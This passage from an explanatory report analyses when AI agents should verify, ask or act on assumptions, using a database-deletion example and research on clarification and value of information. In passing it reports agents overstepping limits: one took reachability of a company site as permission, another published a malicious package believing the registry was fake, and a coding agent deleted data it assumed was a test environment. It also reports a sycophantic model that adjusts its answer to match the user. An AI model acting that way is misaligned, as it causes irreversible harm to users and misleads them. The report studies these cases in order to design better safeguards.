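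The reports may also have failed to help because the observers' task was harder than the one in which Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped. The long conversations contained several possible causes of a decision, so even a correct explanation might not mention the particular edit that an observer had to judge. But this does not explain why the reports made strong observers worse. For that to happen, the reports must have contained misleading claims that the observers believed.

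There is some evidence that the observer test missed real improvement. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, all the models trained to write reports named that trigger more often than before. They consider this result preliminary because the same automated process produced both the training reports and the answers.

The training method and the format of the explanation may also matter. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning after imitation helped models explain themselves across a wider range of tasks. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained Tulu 2 models (2023) to name the one word that most affected their answer. This also made the models better at rewriting a sentence to flip the answer.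 The improvement carried over only partly to new classification tasks.

For an agent, the most important difference is probably between judging a premise that somebody else has named and finding it unaided. Karvonen and colleagues got consistent gains from yes-or-no questions, but mixed results when the model had to identify the causes itself. An agent trained on such questions might correctly answer that it would keep the old copy if the billing program used it, but only after somebody had thought to ask about the billing program.

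### Accurate reports of bad decisions

Hase and Potts give an example of a model that became more honest without making a better decision. A user asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and made clear that they thought she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and gave reasons of its own. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. By design, the method rewards a model only for revealing what it relies on, whatever that is.

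Such an admission is useful because a reader can see the problem and disregard the answer. But an agent that ignores a danger may have nothing to admit. An agent that would delete the old copy regardless of what the log shows gets the full reward for an explanation that doesn't mention other programs, and a user who reads that explanation can't tell whether the agent checked for them or never considered them. The user can learn more by asking the agent what it would do if the billing program still used the copy. If the agent accurately answers that it would delete the copy anyway, the user knows to stop it.

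To improve the decision itself, the trainer needs a separate reward based on what the agent should have done. In the database task, this reward would penalise deleting the copy when the log shows the billing program, even if the agent explains its decision accurately. Once the agent's decision depends on the log, the reward for accurate reports will also favour reports that mention other programs.

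## Deciding whether to check, ask, state the assumption or proceed

An agent that has found a decision-critical assumption still has to choose what to do about it. It can work through five questions in order:

1. Can it find the answer itself? Searching a log or reading a file takes none of the user's time, so the agent should usually try this before asking.
2. Can the user answer? Users know what they want, but they may not know which programs read a database.
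3. What does asking cost? The user has to stop and think, and the work may have to wait for a reply.
4. Can anyone undo the action? If so, a wrong assumption costs only the time and money needed to repair the damage.
5. Will the user notice an error and correct it? Being able to undo a mistake is no help if nobody knows about it.

Only someone with authority over a system can give permission to change it, so an agent can't find out whether it has permission by testing what it is able to do. Claude Opus 4.7 made this mistake in one of the 2026 incidents, when it took being able to reach a company's site as a sign that the site was part of its exercise.

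### Putting a price on the question

In the database move, suppose there is a 5% chance that another program reads the old copy. Deleting without asking is worth 50, keeping the copy is worth 80, and getting a correct answer before acting is worth 99. If we subtract 5 for the burden on the user, asking is worth 94, and if we subtract 15, it is worth 84. Both values are above 80, so the agent should ask in either case.

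At a 1% chance of a reader, deleting without asking is worth 90, and a correct answer raises this to 99.8. If asking subtracts 5, it is worth 94.8, so the agent should ask. If asking subtracts 15, it is worth 84.8, so the agent should delete the copy without asking. In general, the agent should ask when the chance of a reader is between about 0.5% and 75% if asking subtracts 5, or between about 1.5% and 25% if it subtracts 15. The agent should delete the copy below those ranges and keep it above them.

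These figures assume that the user always knows the answer. Let *r* be the chance that the agent hears about a reader, if there is one, before it deletes the copy. The news could come from the connection log, from the user's answer, or from the user objecting to a stated assumption. At a 5% chance of a reader, the plan of deleting the copy unless the agent hears of one is worth

95 + 0.05 × (80*r* − 900(1 − *r*)) = 50 + 49*r*

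before any cost of asking. The table applies this to several plans, and treats searching the log and reading a statement as free.

| Plan, at a 5% chance of a reader | Question costs 5 | Question costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the copy without asking | 80 | 80 |
| Search a log that shows 90% of readers | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Ask a user who always knows | 94 | 84 |
| Ask a user who would miss one reader in ten | 89.1 | 79.1 |
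| Announce the deletion to a user who reads half of such messages | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Announce that the copy will stay unless the user approves deletion, to the same user | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Searching the log also reduces the need to ask. If the log shows no reader, the chance that one exists falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and a perfect answer is worth only 5.1. Asking is then barely worthwhile if it costs 5 and not worthwhile if it costs 15.

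The last two rows differ in what happens if the user doesn't reply. When the agent announces a deletion, it deletes the copy unless the user objects. This is better than keeping the copy only if more than 61% of users read the announcement in time to object. For it to be better than asking a user who always knows the answer, that share must be above 90% if the question costs 5, or above 69% if it costs 15. When the agent instead says that it will keep the copy unless the user approves the deletion, an unread message only means paying for a second server a little longer. So an agent that states an assumption instead of asking about it should default to the action it would choose if it couldn't get a reply.

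If the hosting company can restore a deleted database within an hour, so that deleting is worth 70 even if there is a reader, the expected value of deleting is 98.5. A perfect answer would add only 0.5, so the agent hardly needs to ask.

### REVOIR

Nobody gives a working agent these probabilities and costs, so it has to estimate them. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that does this without any extra training. At each turn it goes through these steps:

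1. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. The agent drafts a response, scores it against each guess, and averages the scores by weight. This is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each question, it picks guesses according to their weights, simulates the answer that a user with that intention would give, revises the weights and drafts a new response. The average score of the new responses, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
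4. If the user will be able to correct the response, the agent simulates corrections in the same way and includes them in the value of acting.
5. The agent asks its best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. When given examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. A model trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, so the examples account for about half of its advantage over the trained model. The penalty for each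 question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so a high penalty doesn't explain why REVOIR asked so few.

In a second test, which used ambiguous questions with several possible answers, the researchers compared REVOIR with two methods that ask clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4 mini, these methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR. This fits the argument from decision analysis that reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal.

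### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose a user asks when a television series began, and the series has an original version and a remake. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the remake. A correct answer is worth 1, and a question or a correction reduces that value by 0.1. If the agent has only one chance to answer, answering immediately is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, answering immediately is worth 0.97, because the user needs to correct it only 30% of the time.

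REVOIR's behavior was consistent with this reasoning. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct answers, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method asked more questions when corrections were possible.

The result depends on the user recognising a wrong answer. The simulated user knew what it had meant and was told to correct any answer that didn't match. A real person would notice if the agent named the wrong version of the series, but might not if the agent gave only a year. In the database move, the user wouldn't notice the mistake until the invoices failed, when it would be too late to correct it.

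Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much ordinary agents reasoned before responding. Above a low level of effort, the GPT-5.4 mini agent asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Small models from Google and Anthropic showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they needed more information. Larger models may behave differently, but a developer shouldn't assume that more time to think will lead an agent to ask better questions.

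REVOIR would need changes before it could protect the old database. Its guesses concern what the user wants, and this user has clearly asked for the deletion. The doubt is about a fact the user may not have considered, so the guesses would have to cover facts as well. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the value of asking both whether anything still reads the database and whether the backup is incomplete. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that tests with real users are an important next step.

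### Confidence and stakes

A simpler rule is for the agent to keep asking questions until it is, say, 90% confident. If there were a 5% chance that something reads the copy, an agent following this rule would be 95% confident that the copy was safe to delete, and would delete it. A 90% threshold suits a guessing game but is much too low for a deletion.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence thresholds with a rule under which the model asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. It tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping online. The reward was 1 for guessing the animal correctly and 10 for a correct diagnosis.

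In two examples, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

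When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini halved its average number of questions about animals, from 8.5 per game to 4.2. Its average for illnesses fell only from 7.6 to 7.0, as it should when a right answer there is worth ten times as much. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour in either task.

Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. The table gives Gemini's combined score for animals and illnesses over a wider range of costs.

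| Cost of a question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the two highest costs, the rule did worse than the best alternative, which at 0.20 was to ask nothing. An agent that correctly estimated the value of its questions would not, on average, do worse than one that never asked, so Gemini must have overestimated what some answers were worth. The rule is sound, but it depends on the model's estimates, and the researchers found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

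The experiments also penalized every question equally. A real user is probably more annoyed by the tenth interruption than the first, and by a question at 3 a.m. than one at noon.

### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value as a task goes on. They took 84 of the shortened requests that Pu and colleagues had created, and gave the agent the missing fact after it had taken a set percentage of the actions it usually needed with a complete request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of the answers, not the agents' skill in seeking them.

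The table shows how often an agent passed in at least one of three attempts. The goal is what the user wants produced, and the input is the data or file to use.

| Missing fact | Complete request | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
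| Goal, coding tasks | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, coding tasks | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action or two. Gulati and colleagues conclude that facts about the input stay useful until about halfway through. The coding tasks support this conclusion better than the tool-use tasks, where the advantage at that point was only three percentage points, or about one case in 28.

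They also say in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still passed 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. An agent can presumably rewrite code near the end, whereas some tool-use tasks leave little room to start again. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and request, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little. A third set of tasks, which simulated office work, was so hard that the timing of the answer had little visible effect.

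In the database move, the agent needs an answer before the deletion. It could ask about other programs before it starts copying, which would give the user about two hours to reply without delaying anything. Asking early therefore reduces the delay a question causes and makes the answer more likely to arrive while it can still affect the decision to delete.

An agent sometimes has to look around before it knows what to ask. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer gaps when it couldn't inspect the databases first. The sensible time to ask is after looking around, which commits the agent to nothing, and before it builds on a guess.

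Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every request lacked something, so 52% isn't obviously too many, though Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too often. GPT-5.2 did complete fewer sessions than Sonnet 4.5 (3% compared with 11%), but the two models differ in many ways besides how they ask questions.

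### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

If an agent tends to overlook gaps while working on a task, a developer can have another agent look for them. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this on software issues with missing information in *Ask or Assume?*. One agent looked for gaps and another wrote the code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair also asked fewer questions about simple issues than about complex ones.

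The result fits the incident replays, in which fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the working copy had explained away. A separate agent has no unfinished plan to protect, but it still has to decide which gaps matter and can miss many of them. *CONTRA* (2026) later reported that Edwards and Schuster's method and plain prompting both often miss necessary questions. Its own method collects a wide range of possible questions, then selects those whose answers would change how the code behaves. With a limit of five questions, this method had the best combination of precision and recall on all four coding agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5. CONTRA's developers ran the comparison themselves, on a single benchmark.

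### What happens when people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 real-world interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude Code has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the model may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

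When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11%. When users interrupted it, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users may have been answering questions the agent should have asked, although the data don't show how many.

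People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble. They may also be attempting harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

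A user who interrupts an agent can stop it from writing more bad code but can't undo a deletion. The user also has to be watching. Most turns in Claude Code lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to read every line of output for that long.

In the database example, *r* depends on whether users read the assumptions an agent states, and none of these figures measures that. Experiments with simulated users can't measure it either, because a simulated user reads every message. In Tang and colleagues' study, the people who played the operator had an app that checked each plan for them, so their rejections don't show what they would have noticed alone. A developer could measure *r* directly by having an agent state some false assumptions in harmless tasks and counting how many users correct.

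The Claude Code data end in early 2026, and Claude itself classified the sessions. Newer models may ask more or less often.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' guidance supports asking about important assumptions but leaves most of the decision to the model. OpenAI (2025) told the assistant, in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, to consider which of its actions depend on what it assumes the user wants and to ask for clarification where appropriate. This is close to a decision-critical assumption, but it covers only assumptions about what the user wants, not assumptions about facts, such as whether a billing program reads a database.

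OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgement for cases their instructions don't cover, but must still respect what people intend and accept human oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the two versions, the model should now seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. That could cover the database move, since a user who knew about the billing program would probably not want the copy deleted.

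Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes says the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation. A model that followed this rule would not have used its belief that the registry was probably fake as a reason to publish a malicious package. The revision also lets users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which Mowshowitz regrets.

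A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article on the revision, quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also trained the released version of Mythos 5 with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The two aims are compatible only if the training correctly distinguishes necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Penalizing necessary questions would teach the model to stay silent when it should ask.

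### Asking less and asking more

Each question interrupts the user, and waiting for an answer can hold up the work. In Anthropic's data, 17% of the times users interrupted Claude, they did so because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A user who starts the database move before bed would be annoyed to find in the morning that the agent had waited all night to be told what to name the new database.

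Needless questions can also make the important ones less effective. Suppose the agent has asked so many that the user now approves half of its requests without thinking. Asking about the billing program then has an *r* of 0.5. Even with nothing subtracted for asking, deleting the copy on the user's approval would be worth 74.5, less than the 80 for keeping it. The approval is then worthless, though the user may still believe it was a safeguard. Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in less friction, but the arithmetic supports its argument here.

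The argument for asking more often is that some harm can't be undone and some errors go unnoticed. In AM-Bench, agents that hadn't been told the constraints usually completed the task but nearly always broke the constraints. A user who sees the completed task has no reason to look for a violation, so REVOIR's argument for acting first and accepting corrections fails in such cases.

Agents don't reliably become more careful as the possible damage grows. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of widely used coding agents on 69 kinds of system administration task, all based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clearly the request stated its aim, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets accounted for most of the actions against the wrong system, while cues about the possible damage only weakly affected what the agents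 did. The models in SAFE did respond to severity, but their prompt described the likely problem and offered an inspection.

These arguments mostly concern different actions, so a developer doesn't have to choose one level of caution for all of them. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked before each of those would stop about once in every 125 actions, and it could ask much less often about the rest. It may not even need to ask before every irreversible action, because some are routine, such as emailing a customer.

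However, the agent may not know which actions are irreversible. The coding agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, and Mythos 5 thought it was uploading its package to a replica. Both agents judged their actions safe because of these false assumptions. It is therefore safer for the harness to require confirmation for deletions, payments and publication, whatever the agent believes. Users are more likely to read a confirmation request if they rarely see one.
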